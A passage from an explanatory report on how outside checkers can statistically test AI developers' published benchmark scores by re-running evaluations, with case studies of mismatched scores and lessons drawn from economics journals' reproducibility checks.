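| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction interval | Just inside | Outside | Number of runs and answer variance |
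| Paired test, both directions | Not significant | Significant | Result on every question |
| Normalised error | −0.95, agrees | −1.9, disagrees | A stated uncertainty |
| Equivalence within 3 points | Not shown | Not shown; gap exceeds tolerance | Number of runs and answer variance |
| Bayes factor, s = 5 points | 1.9 to 1 for a difference | Over 200 to 1 for a difference | Number of runs and answer variance |

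### When the claim is a lead over a rival

Suppose the developer published its 70.0% to show that its model beats a rival, which scored 64.0% on the same questions. The checker re-runs both and gets 64.6% for the developer's model and 64.0% for the rival, so the lead shrinks from 6.0 points to 0.6. If the two models' answers vary equally, the standard error of the lead is again 2.8 points with one run of each model.

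Uri Simonsohn proposed a test for such claims in *Small telescopes* (2015). The title refers to an astronomer who claims to have seen a planet through a small telescope. If a larger telescope shows nothing, the original sighting is in doubt. The checker calculates the smallest lead that the developer's test had at least a 33% chance of detecting, which is 1.52 standard errors, or 4.3 points. The claim fails if the lead in the re-run is significantly smaller than that.

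With one re-run of each model, 0.6 is 1.3 standard errors below 4.3, short of the 1.645 that a one-sided test requires. But with four re-runs, it is 2.6 standard errors below, so the claim fails. Simonsohn (2013), in *The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size*, calls results like the first uninformative rather than failures to replicate. He calculates that a replication needs 2.5 times the original sample for an 80% chance of an informative failure. On a fixed set of questions, that means about five re-runs for every two runs by the developer.

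The same post warns against using the published effect to set the size of a replication. Journals favour significant results, which tend to be overestimates. If the original studies had a 50% chance of detecting the true effect, replications sized this way for 80% power would have only 51%. Developers that advertise only the comparisons they win would produce the same bias.

The replication Bayes factor also suits a claimed lead. Verhagen and Wagenmakers proposed it in 2014, according to *The sceptical Bayes factor for the assessment of replication success* (2020). It compares "no lead" with "a lead of about the size that the original data suggest". *Bayesian Approaches to Designing Replication Studies* (2022) gives the formula, in which θ is the observed lead and σ its standard error, with o for the original and r for the re-run:

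BF<sub>R</sub> = √(1 + σ<sub>o</sub>²/σ<sub>r</sub>²) × exp(−½ [θ<sub>r</sub>²/σ<sub>r</sub>² − (θ<sub>r</sub> − θ<sub>o</sub>)²/(σ<sub>o</sub>² + σ<sub>r</sub>²)])

One re-run of each model gives odds of 3.4 to 1 in favour of no lead, and four re-runs of each give 8.7 to 1. A single re-run gives substantial evidence here because the alternative is a specific lead of about 6 points. An observed lead of 0.6 points is much less likely if that is the true lead than if there is none.

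### Testing in the direction that matters

The concern is that reported scores may be too high on capability benchmarks and too low on dangerous-capability tests, so a checker can use a one-sided test. This puts the whole 5% risk of a false alarm in the suspected direction and lowers the threshold for significance from 1.96 standard errors to 1.645. If the 198 questions are a capability benchmark, the gap of 1.9 standard errors is significant under this test after one run each.

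The checker has to choose the direction before the re-run. Someone who looks at the scores first and then tests in whichever direction they differ has a 10% chance of a false alarm. Some results need a test in both directions. For example, a developer might advertise a cyber score to security companies while also relying on it to argue that the model is below a danger threshold.

If the 198 questions test dangerous knowledge, a re-run score of 64.6% is no evidence that the developer understated its result. But a large drop from the reported score could mean that the checker's set-up is preventing the model from doing its best, so the checker should find the cause before accepting the reported score.

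Danger claims should also face a different burden of proof, because a small re-run can easily miss an understatement. It is safer to require the upper end of the equivalence interval to be below the tolerance. The virology test had a reported score of 44% and a tolerance of 3 points. If it had 200 questions and the same answer variance, a re-run at exactly 44% wouldn't pass with one run each, because the upper end of the interval would be 4.7 points above the reported score. With four runs each, the upper end would be 2.3 points above, and the result would pass.

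### Small test sets and reports of zero failures

Most of these formulas assume that chance variation follows a bell curve, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions to see how often the intervals contained the true score. At 100 questions, intervals that should have contained it 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the data, also performed poorly.

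Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals or simple Bayesian ones, which take a few lines of code. The choice makes little difference in the example, where the usual formula and Wilson's both give an interval of about 58–71% for the re-run's generalized accuracy. A paired test can use an exact calculation instead of the bell curve approximation. For the 22–11 split, the exact calculation gives an 8% chance of a result at least that uneven, compared with 6% from the approximation.

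The usual standard error formula doesn't work when a developer reports no failures. Suppose a model gave no dangerous answers to 500 harmful requests. The formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the true failure rate were certain to be zero. But if the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − r)<sup>500</sup>, which is 5% when r is 0.6%. The test therefore can't rule out a failure rate of about 0.6% at 95% confidence. This limit is approximately three divided by the number of requests, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 requests without a failure.

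A few failures in a re-run can be consistent with a report of zero failures. If the checker also makes 500 requests and the true failure rate is low and unchanged, each failure is equally likely to turn up in either run. The chance that all of them turn up in the re-run is 25% for two failures, 6% for four and 3% for five, so the checker needs at least five to call the two results inconsistent at the 5% level. However, a single genuine failure refutes a claim that the model never gives dangerous answers.

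A re-run that finds no failures can be even less informative. If the true failure rate is 0.6%, a checker who makes only 50 requests has a 74% chance of seeing none. Repeating the developer's 500 requests many times would measure the failure rate on those requests more precisely, but wouldn't show how the model responds to other requests.

### Testing many results at once

If a checker tests 12 honest results at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or 46%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. The checker then tests each result at the 0.42% level, which raises the threshold in a one-directional test from 1.645 standard errors to 2.64. This limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%, even if the results are correlated because they share a harness.

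The correction makes real misreports harder to catch. With one run each, the chance of flagging a score inflated by 5.4 points falls from 60% to 23%. Holm's method is slightly less strict and gives the same protection. The checker ranks the results from the most to the least surprising, tests the most surprising at 5%/12, the next at 5%/11 and so on, and stops at the first that isn't significant.

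The false discovery rate is a looser standard. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results, rather than the chance of any false alarm. That is reasonable for deciding which results deserve more runs, but too loose for publicly accusing a developer. A checker can screen all 12 results at the 5% level, then repeat the tests only for those flagged. But if the developer's score was lucky, it will look inflated in every repeat, so the checker also needs to ask the developer for more runs.

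A claim that all 12 results agree needs no correction for multiple comparisons, provided each result passes its own equivalence test. The claim would be made wrongly only if every result that doesn't agree passed its test, which is no more likely than any one of them passing.

Looking only for individually significant gaps can also miss a pattern across results, as it would in Epoch AI's comparison. Seven of the eight published scores there came from the developers themselves, and six of those seven were higher than Epoch AI's, by 1.4 points on average. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower, at least six of seven would be higher about 6% of the time. The pattern only hints at inflation, and a difference in prompts or harnesses could also explain it.

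### Stopping early to save money

Repeated runs are expensive, so a checker may want to look at the results as they come in and stop once the answer is clear. An ordinary significance test isn't valid when used this way. If the checker tests after each of four equal batches of runs and stops at the first significant gap, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 13%.

Group-sequential designs correct for repeated looks by requiring a larger gap at each look than a single test would. For four looks, the common O'Brien–Fleming version requires a gap of about 4.0 standard errors at the first, then 2.9, 2.3 and 2.0. The checker can stop early only for a very large gap, but the final test is almost as sensitive as an ordinary one.

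A sequential likelihood-ratio test lets the checker decide after each question whether to stop. It uses only the questions on which the two runs disagree. If the reported score is accurate, half of these disagreements should favour the developer's run. Suppose two-thirds would if the score were inflated enough to matter. Each disagreement that favours the developer's run then multiplies the odds of inflation by 4/3, and each that favours the re-run multiplies them by 2/3. The checker starts at odds of 1 to 1 and stops when they reach 20 to 1 either way. This limits the chance of wrongly finding inflation to 5%, and the chance of missing inflation of that size to 5%.

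The 22–11 split gives odds of 6.5 to 1 in favour of inflation, so the checker would continue. If a second pair of runs disagreed at the same rate, the odds would pass 20 to 1 a little over halfway through. On average, this method needs 50 to 60 disagreements, compared with about 92 for a fixed test with the same error rates. The questions must be in random order, because several similar ones in a row could push the odds across a limit. Stopping early tends to exaggerate the gap, so the checker shouldn't treat it as a precise estimate of the inflation.

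### Consistent, inconsistent or inconclusive

A checker can build a decision rule from the equivalence interval. Before the re-run, the checker writes down the tolerance, the direction, the maximum number of runs and any correction for multiple tests. The table assumes a tolerance of 3 points in both directions.

| Verdict | Condition | Example | Information required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistent | The whole interval is within the tolerance | Eight runs each, gap of −0.5: interval from −2.2 to 1.2 | Matched settings; answer variance; several runs by both sides |
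| Inconsistent | The whole interval is outside the tolerance | Four runs each, gap of −5.4: interval from −7.7 to −3.1 | Matched settings; answer variance; fewer runs if the gap is large |
| Inconclusive | The interval crosses the limit of the tolerance | One run each, gap of −5.4: interval from −10.1 to −0.7 | The smallest gap the re-run could detect; what would settle the matter |

If only one direction matters, the checker ignores the limit on the other side. The one-run example is inconclusive even though its gap was significant in the one-directional test. The test showed that the developer's score was probably too high by some amount, but the rule requires evidence that it was too high by more than 3 points. A gap can also be statistically significant and still count as consistent if the whole interval lies within the tolerance.

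A verdict of "inconsistent" means the scores differ materially, but the checker still has to find the cause before calling the reported score a misreport. If the example were one of 12 re-runs and the checker used the Bonferroni correction, reaching that verdict would take about ten runs each instead of four.

A checker should estimate the answer variance from results on individual questions, because estimating it from the spread of a few overall scores is far less reliable. In a simulation by Wang with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions.

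When a verdict is inconclusive, the checker should state whether the cause was too few re-runs or too little information from the developer. Suppose the developer ran the 198 questions once and published only the overall score. The checker would have to assume the largest possible answer variance. The interval would then extend at least 5.4 points either side of the gap, so no number of re-runs could show agreement within 3 points. Even if the developer revealed that the answer variance was 0.08, the interval would extend at least 3.3 points either side, which is still too wide. The checker could call the score consistent only if the developer ran the test again or shared results from unpublished runs.

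## What re-runs of developers' results have found

When outsiders have repeated developers' tests on public question sets that are cheap to run, their scores have mostly agreed with the published ones. The largest known gaps are on tests of dangerous capabilities, where outsiders have sometimes got far higher scores than the developer did. Few of these comparisons were exact re-runs, because outsiders seldom had the developer's full settings.

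### Published scores on science questions

The clearest comparison is on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI took eight developers and chose each one's best-performing model among those it had tested itself. It collected the published scores from papers, blog posts and model documentation.

| Model | Developer | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
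| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | Alibaba | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. The other seven scores were on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's.

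Epoch AI divided each gap between a reported score and its own by the standard error of its own score. The two largest gaps, for Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large, were each exactly one standard error, in line with Epoch AI's conclusion that systematic overstatement is rare. This method treats Epoch AI's score as the true one, so a fault in its set-up would look like an error by the developer. Epoch AI also found no evidence that developers had used majority voting, in which a model answers each question many times and submits its most common answer, which could raise a score.

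Epoch AI had already found a mismatch on the same test for a model outside these eight. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI believes different settings caused the gap, but it couldn't identify which ones because organisations that run benchmarks often don't report their prompt and temperature.

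GPQA Diamond is also unusually easy to repeat. The Decoder, reporting on Epoch AI's wider analysis of benchmarking, described how many small differences in software and services add up to scores far from those the developers reported. Evaluators then need laborious and expensive experiments to replicate known results.

A larger comparison, described on the unsigned project page *How We Built This*, found an even smaller average gap. It matched developers' scores with independent ones, mainly from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models. In data up to 21 March 2026, developers' scores were about 0.2 points higher on average. The project started with more than 7,000 scores, but only 15 benchmarks had enough matched pairs to be useful.

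An average that small is weak evidence that individual scores are accurate, since a score ten points too high and another ten points too low would cancel out. The project also excluded pairs whose gap was more than three standard deviations from the benchmark's average, to keep data-entry errors from distorting the results, but a large misreport would look much the same as one of those errors. In its own audit, the project found 27 problems with its method, including a bias towards reasoning models.

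### Danger tests where outsiders scored higher

RE-Bench is a set of research engineering tasks that METR built to compare AI agents with human experts. A model scores 0 if it matches the reference solution it is given at the start, and 1 if it matches an expert's solution. Anthropic ran modified versions of four of the tasks for its Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card, and the model averaged 0.24.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, compared this with earlier results in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025). Anthropic had reported a score of 0.21 for its previous model, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model. That gap of 0.30 was ten times the improvement Anthropic measured between its two models.

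Anthropic's system card says that its scores aren't directly comparable with METR's because their infrastructure differs. Stein-Perlman suspects that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but he acknowledges that METR's way of reporting results is complicated and that he hadn't investigated it. Changing how attempts are counted can by itself produce a larger gap. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* reports that Google DeepMind first gave a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

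The same choice affects another result in Anthropic's system card. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved an average of 9.65 of 42 hard programming tasks, or 23%, against a danger threshold of 50%. Anthropic had previously planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, reasoning that developers could probably turn an occasional success into a reliable one. Under that rule, a task the model solves 10% of the time would have a 65% chance of counting as passed.

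The gap was larger for Meta's cyber evaluations. In CyberSecEval 2, Meta reported low scores and concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. According to Stein-Perlman, other researchers then let a model reason step by step and use tools, and the score on one test rose from 5% to 100%. In the next version of the evaluation, Meta acknowledged the lack of tools and step-by-step reasoning as a limitation but kept the same method.

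Neither case shows that a developer misreported a score, and Meta's method may well have produced the 5%. The mistake was to treat the score of a model without tools as evidence of what attackers could do with a model. Stein-Perlman doesn't think the model in the Meta case was dangerous, but he objects that Meta's tests couldn't have ruled out that it was.

A developer can easily under-elicit a model without intending to deceive. Good elicitation takes time, and no score shows when a team has done enough. METR, which doesn't sell models, did only basic elicitation for *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) and warned that nobody can prove that a technique can't be improved. A developer also has less reason to question a reassuring result than an alarming one. To show dishonesty, a checker would need evidence such as internal records of a stronger run that the developer left out.

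### Reflection 70B and the gpt-oss review

In September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, which he called the best open model in the world. He had built it on one of Meta's Llama models and published scores that rivalled those of the leading closed models. Artificial Analysis and others ran the weights he had released and got much lower scores. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and replaced the weights, but the dispute continued. A private version that he offered to some testers did better, and users suspected that it was passing their questions to another company's model. In October the founder of Glaive, which had supplied the training data, said that a bug in the scoring code had inflated two of the mathematics scores.

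Outsiders could refute the claim within days because they had the weights and the tests were public. When they ran the model, the released weights didn't reproduce the published scores, but they couldn't tell from this whether the cause was a problem with the upload, an error in the scoring code or deceit.

In October 2025, METR published a review of OpenAI's claim that even a retrained version of gpt-oss stayed below the company's "High" capability threshold. METR did not repeat OpenAI's experiments. It received a draft paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from o4-mini, an earlier model that OpenAI had retrained in a similar way. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it adopted nine.

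One of METR's recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten experts on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so METR thought this test could decide whether a model counted as High and asked for further checks. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and re-ran all the models. It also retrained gpt-oss on protocols with deliberate errors, to make its training more like the test.

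An exact re-run would have repeated the original training and missed that improvement. But METR couldn't confirm in its review that OpenAI's code had produced the final scores, and the transcripts it initially saw came from a different model. METR also couldn't judge how close gpt-oss was to the danger threshold. OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but didn't disclose them.

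Reviewing a developer's argument can also expose weaknesses unrelated to a score. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In it, METR cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic used, and objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

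### Scores that repeat exactly and still mislead

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests, which rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set. A model that solved every task correctly could therefore score only about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training, which can raise scores. The same year, it found many defective tasks in the related SWE-bench Pro.

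A checker who re-runs such a benchmark with the same tests will reproduce both kinds of error. Poor work can also pass the tests. METR reported in March 2026 that many solutions passing SWE-bench's tests wouldn't be good enough to merge into a project's main code.

These problems aren't confined to programming. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* reports that researchers evaluated thousands of benchmarks and concluded that about 5% could have serious flaws. A re-run that matches the developer's result therefore supports the statement "the model scored 70% on this test", but a claim about the model's programming ability also depends on the quality of the tasks. The checker can read a sample of the failed answers for correct ones that the tests rejected, and a sample of the passes for shortcuts.

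### Finding the cause of a mismatch

Suppose, as in the GPQA-sized example, that the developer reported 70.0% and the re-run gave 64.6%, with four runs on each side. That mismatch is too large to put down to ordinary variation. The checker can work through the possible causes in the order below, which leaves the most serious accusation until last.

| Possible cause | Evidence that confirms it or rules it out |
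| --- | --- |
| Version | Fingerprints of the two snapshots; a re-run on the right one |
| Settings | The original configuration file; a re-run that changes only the settings that differ |
| Harness | The same snapshot and settings in both sides' software |
| Grader | Both graders' marks on the same stored answers |
| Variance | Results by question from several runs on each side |
| Selection among runs | A complete log of runs, compared with the published score |
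| Fabrication | Original transcripts and scoring records that can't account for the score |

The checker should first confirm that both sides tested the same version of the model, because the other checks mean little if they didn't. A gap between results can also have several causes at once. OpenAI claimed over 25% for o3 on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but Epoch AI got around 10% with a different set-up and an updated edition of the test, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. The checker should therefore change one thing at a time and record how much of the gap each change removes.

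When a re-run gives a different score from the developer's, the checker can test whether the harness or the grader is responsible by scoring the stored answers with both graders, without running the model again. If the marks match, the difference comes from how the two sides produced the answers. If they don't, the checker can read the answers that were marked differently. Epoch AI found that Yi-34B-Chat scored 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the scoring script gave no credit for answers in the wrong format. The checker can re-score answers while waiting for the developer's configuration files.

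The checker already allowed for variance when calling the scores inconsistent, but may have underestimated it, for example because a server fault affected many questions in one run. The checker can test this by running the evaluation again on different days.

Publishing only the best of several runs creates a gap of predictable size between the reported score and a re-run. In the example, a single run has a standard deviation of 2.0 points. Publishing the best of five runs would raise the score by 2.3 points on average, and the best of 20 by 3.7 points, so selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 5.4 points. A complete log of runs can show whether the developer published its best one.

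Selecting among answers within a run, by contrast, can be part of the stated method. For some of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's published scores, the model generated 256 responses and a second, trained model picked the best, as *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* describes. Anthropic also published single-attempt scores. A checker who compared a single attempt with the higher score would be using the wrong settings, and the developer wouldn't have misreported anything.

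Concluding that a result was fabricated requires positive evidence, such as altered transcripts or a score that was in the draft before anyone ran the test. A missing log isn't enough, since honest teams lose files too. If the records are gone, the checker can ask the developer to repeat the test under observation. If the developer can't get close to its published score, the result is unsupported, but the checker still doesn't know whether anyone invented it.

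The developer should see the results for each question and have a fixed time to reply before the checker names a cause. The checker can treat the reply as a prediction to test. If the developer says the checker's token limit was too low, raising it should close the gap, and most of the newly correct answers should be to questions where the old limit cut the model off. The checker also needs evidence that the developer used the higher limit in the original run. Otherwise the developer could try many settings after the mismatch and offer whichever one gives the published score. The checker should also date each explanation before testing it, so that it's easier to notice if the developer's account keeps changing.

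If the gap remains after these checks, the checker can publish the score as unreproduced, with the causes it ruled out and the developer's reply.

### How often developers misreport

These cases can't show how often developers misreport results, because they weren't chosen at random. Epoch AI picked leading models and a test that is easy to repeat, where developers have good reason to be careful, so its findings probably make developers look more accurate than they are. The Reflection 70B and Meta cases, which became known because the gaps were so large, probably make developers look less accurate than they are.

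Even a random sample the size of Epoch AI's would leave the rate of misreporting uncertain. If seven randomly chosen scores from developers all proved accurate, the true rate could still be as high as 35%, at 95% confidence.

Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark in their database, so most results had no second score to compare. Of the roughly 900 other pairs, 7.2% had scores from different parties that differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold. The figure was higher for the 181 cases where several organisations reported the same measure. Neither figure is a rate of misreporting, because the parties may have used different settings.

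Results that come only from developers are most common on agent benchmarks (15.1%) and general ones (12.5%), and rare on public safety benchmarks (0.8%). Differences in harnesses and scoring also leave the most room for error on agent tests. To estimate how often reported results fail to hold up, checkers would have to draw results at random from many developers' system cards, including the expensive tests, and publish every outcome. If 59 such results all held up, the failure rate would probably be below 5%.

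## What journals learned from re-running authors' code

Economics journals have long faced a problem similar to verifying AI developers' results. Authors report numbers from their own analysis, and referees rarely see the data or code. Some journals now have a data editor, who receives both before publication, has someone run the code, and compares the output with the paper's tables and figures.

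### One paper's path through the American Economic Association

The American Economic Association (AEA), which publishes the *American Economic Review*, appointed Lars Vilhuber of Cornell University as its first data editor in 2018. His lab began checking papers in September 2019.

A check starts after a journal's editor has accepted a paper on condition that it passes. According to the Labor Dynamics Institute's manual, *AEA Jira workflow*, the authors send in their manuscript with a form showing where they have deposited their replication package of data, code and instructions. If they can't share the raw data, the American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy* still requires the programs that turned those data into the dataset they analysed. The institute runs the package and writes a report without talking to the authors. If the report lists changes to make, the authors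 make them and resubmit. This cycle repeats until the package is acceptable, according to the AEA Data Editor's *What to expect next*.

The economist Arthur Seibold has described going through this process with a paper that used confidential German pension data. The *American Economic Review* conditionally accepted the paper in June 2020. He spent a week at the pension fund re-running the whole analysis, found one small error in his results and told the editor. He submitted the package in August. The data editor asked for revisions in October because some required elements were missing, and final acceptance came in December. Because the data were confidential, the lab only checked the package by hand.

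The lab handles about 400 articles a year. The AEA Data Editor counts roughly 2,791 manuscripts and 4,470 reports since the checks began, or 1.6 reports per manuscript, and most papers need no more than two rounds. Undergraduates do almost all the checks after about 20 hours of training. Vilhuber, Sachdev and Nizard write in *Practical Training in Reproducible Methods for Undergraduates* that the students learn to fix code in unfamiliar software, notice when the authors' instructions are wrong, and recognise when someone else should do the job. *Teaching for large-scale Reproducibility Verification* (2022) discloses that the AEA funds the work, but Vilhuber expects the AEA to cut the budget.

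### Outside verifiers and confidential data

The *American Journal of Political Science* had an outside archive, the Odum Institute at the University of North Carolina, re-run authors' code. Under a policy adopted in 2015, the journal published a quantitative paper only after the institute's staff had reproduced the paper's results.

Cascad, a French non-profit certifier, specialises in data that journals can't easily get. Christophe Pérignon and Christophe Hurlin founded it in 2019. The AEA first approached it about a paper that used restricted French data, which Vilhuber had no permission to see. By 2024 cascad had done about 80 checks for the AEA and Britain's Royal Economic Society, Pérignon writes in *The Role of Third-Party Verification in Research Reproducibility*. Its staff recreate the authors' computing environment, run all the code, and compare every number and curve with the manuscript.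 The journal's data editor then decides whether the paper passes, since cascad may not know the field's standards.

Since 2020 cascad has worked with CASD, a secure French data centre that holds confidential records from 378 sources. Pérignon cites a count of 134 articles based on CASD data, published in 91 journals. Without this arrangement, each journal would have had to go through a long accreditation process to check its few papers.

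The AEA sends papers to outside verifiers about a dozen times a year. Vilhuber (2025) argues in *Best Practices for Reproducible Science* that believing a third party's verdict requires trust, transparency and common methods.

### Reproduction, robustness and replication

A data editor's check is a computational reproduction, which runs the same code on the same data, while a replication uses new data. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) adds a third category, robustness, for results that hold under other reasonable choices in analysing the same data.

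| Check in social science | Data | Method | Closest check of an AI evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computational reproduction | Same | Same | Re-scoring stored answers; re-running the test |
| Robustness check | Same | Changed | Same tasks with another harness or grader |
| Replication | New | Same or similar | Fresh test of the same property |

Re-scoring existing answers is closer to computational reproduction than a re-run is, because in a re-run the model writes new answers. But a re-run keeps the developer's tasks, snapshot and method, so it belongs in the first row, even though the Frontier Model Forum calls it "replication testing".

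Replications usually have lower success rates than reproductions. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) judged its replications by 13 measures, which gave success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%. A failed replication doesn't show that the original authors misreported anything, since their result may have been a fluke or may not hold elsewhere.

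### How often published results reproduce

Chang and Li tried to reproduce 67 macroeconomics papers published in leading journals between 2008 and 2013 and succeeded with 22 (33%). These figures come from *Reproducibility in Management Science* by Fišar, Greiner and colleagues (2023), which reviews earlier studies and reports a much larger test by the same team.

*Management Science*, a business journal, first encouraged authors to share data and code, then required it for papers submitted from June 2019. More than 700 volunteers spent over 6,500 hours trying to reproduce articles from before and after the change. An algorithm matched them to articles by field, software skills and access to databases. They couldn't contact the authors, and they had to upload log files or screenshots as evidence of their work.

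| Articles | Before the policy | After the policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reproduced fully or with minor issues, all articles | 6.6% of 332 | 67.5% of 419 |
| The same, counting only articles with a package | 55% of 40 | 67.5% of 419 |
| The same, leaving out articles whose data or software the volunteers couldn't get | 76% of 29 | 95.3% of 297 |

The first row shows a very large improvement, mainly because few authors had shared anything voluntarily. Fišar and colleagues warn that they can't attribute all of it to the policy, since authors' attitudes may have changed anyway and older code may have stopped working on newer software. The 40 early packages also came from authors who had chosen to share.

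Brodeur and colleagues examined 110 articles published in 2022 and 2023 by 12 economics and political science journals that require authors to provide data and code. Teams of researchers could reproduce the results of 85% of the articles. The teams didn't count it as a failure if they had to fix file paths or install missing software. Brodeur and colleagues describe 85% as a possible upper bound, because the articles weren't chosen at random and the journals are unusually strict. In *Half the Building Is Still Standing (Or, On Nature's SocSci Replication Piece)*, Saunders contrasts this rate with 53.6% in SCORE, a project that covered older papers.

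The teams also changed some of the authors' choices, such as which control variables to include. Of the statistically significant results, 72% stayed significant and in the same direction. Teams with more coding experience found that a smaller share held up, perhaps because they were better at spotting weak points. The same could happen with AI evaluations, so a check that found no problems would be weaker evidence if the checker was inexperienced.

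### Missing material, broken code and wrong results

Fišar and colleagues recorded why the volunteers couldn't reproduce 136 of the articles published under the new policy. Some articles had more than one problem.

| Type of failure | Reason | Share of the 136 articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing material | No access to the data | 88% |
| Missing material | Code or functions absent | 13% |
| Missing material | Too little documentation | 7% |
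| Code that wouldn't run | Errors the volunteers couldn't fix | 5% |
| Code that wouldn't run | Software or hardware problems | 3% |
| Different results | Output differed from the article | 4% |

The last row amounts to six articles. The true number could be higher, because nobody can find a wrong result in an analysis they can't run. An unsuccessful reproduction is therefore usually a sign of an incomplete package, and is weak evidence about whether the published numbers are right.

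Code can reproduce a published table exactly and still contain errors. Brodeur and colleagues found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies they examined, not counting trivial faults such as broken file paths. In the worst cases, authors had duplicated observations on a large scale, mislabelled which subjects received the treatment, or used a different statistical model from the one in the article. The teams found these errors by reading the code, and a checker of AI evaluations should also read the code before trusting a matching score.

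### What a checker of AI evaluations can borrow

The most useful lesson is to require a complete, runnable package for every result, including those the checker doesn't plan to re-run. Encouraging authors to share without requiring it has little effect. The *Journal of Financial Economics* did this for a decade, and *The Economics of Research Reproducibility* (Colliard, Hurlin and Pérignon, 2022) found that only 67 of 1,347 papers had data or code on the journal's website. In the journals that Brodeur and colleagues studied, the share of papers with packages rose from 59% in 2014 to about 90% in 2021–2023. Where a journal appointed a data editor, much of the improvement came within a year.

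Seibold found that preparing a package can also expose mistakes before anyone else looks at it. An AI developer that had to assemble the prompts, settings, harness code and stored answers behind each of its 80 results would probably find some of its own errors. The checker would then spend less of its budget working out what the developer had done.

Volunteer editors at *Management Science* review every replication package for completeness and try to run the code if the data are included, but they don't compare the output with the article. Even so, volunteers who later tried to reproduce the journal's results succeeded for 95% of the articles they were able to test.

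Authors also tend to cooperate with checks. Brodeur and colleagues sent each report to the original authors before releasing it, and about 95% replied. Around two-thirds of the teams said the exchange had improved their report, often because the authors explained a variable or supplied data. Disagreement remained over only 23% of the articles. The organisers had told the teams that the aim wasn't to prove results wrong, which may have helped. AI developers have more money at stake than professors do, but many mismatches in AI evaluations also come from a missing setting that the developer could supply.

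A developer with confidential material could do what CASD does and let a trusted checker work inside a secure environment. One accredited checker could serve several regulators or customers, so the developer wouldn't have to send secret biology questions or model weights to each of them. A weaker alternative, as in Seibold's case, is for the checker to inspect the package without seeing the data.

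About half of the *Management Science* articles that volunteers couldn't verify came with logs of all their results. For 60% of the articles with logs, the volunteers judged the published results consistent with them. Stored transcripts could allow the same partial check of an AI evaluation that is too dangerous to hand over.

### Where journals have it easier

Journals can withhold publication, which gives authors a strong reason to answer quickly. Seibold had to fix his package before his paper could be published. An AI developer publishes its own system card, often on the day it releases the model, and most checkers have no power to delay the card or the release.

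Statistical code, unlike a language model, also gives nearly the same output every time, so it is reasonable to expect exact agreement. There are exceptions, and one of Brodeur and colleagues' teams got noticeably different estimates from another version of the same software. When two volunteers disagreed about a *Management Science* article, Fišar and colleagues used the more favourable report, because a mistake is unlikely to produce exactly the authors' numbers. That reasoning fails for a single AI score, because a faulty set-up can match it by luck.

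Looser rules for agreement don't transfer well to AI evaluations either. *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (2026) used a "replication agent" to reproduce results from journal packages, and graded each one as exact, approximate or failed. An approximate match had the same sign as the original and was within 10% of it. If a developer reported a virology score of 49%, that rule would accept a re-run score as high as 53.9%, even if the danger threshold were 50%.

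Someone with a complete replication package and the right software can re-run an economics paper's code for years without the authors' help. But re-running an AI evaluation requires the model itself, which is a commercial product that the developer can withdraw. The nearest equivalent in publishing is a dataset owned by a company, and lack of access to data was the main reason checks failed at *Management Science*.

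### Machine learning's own programmes

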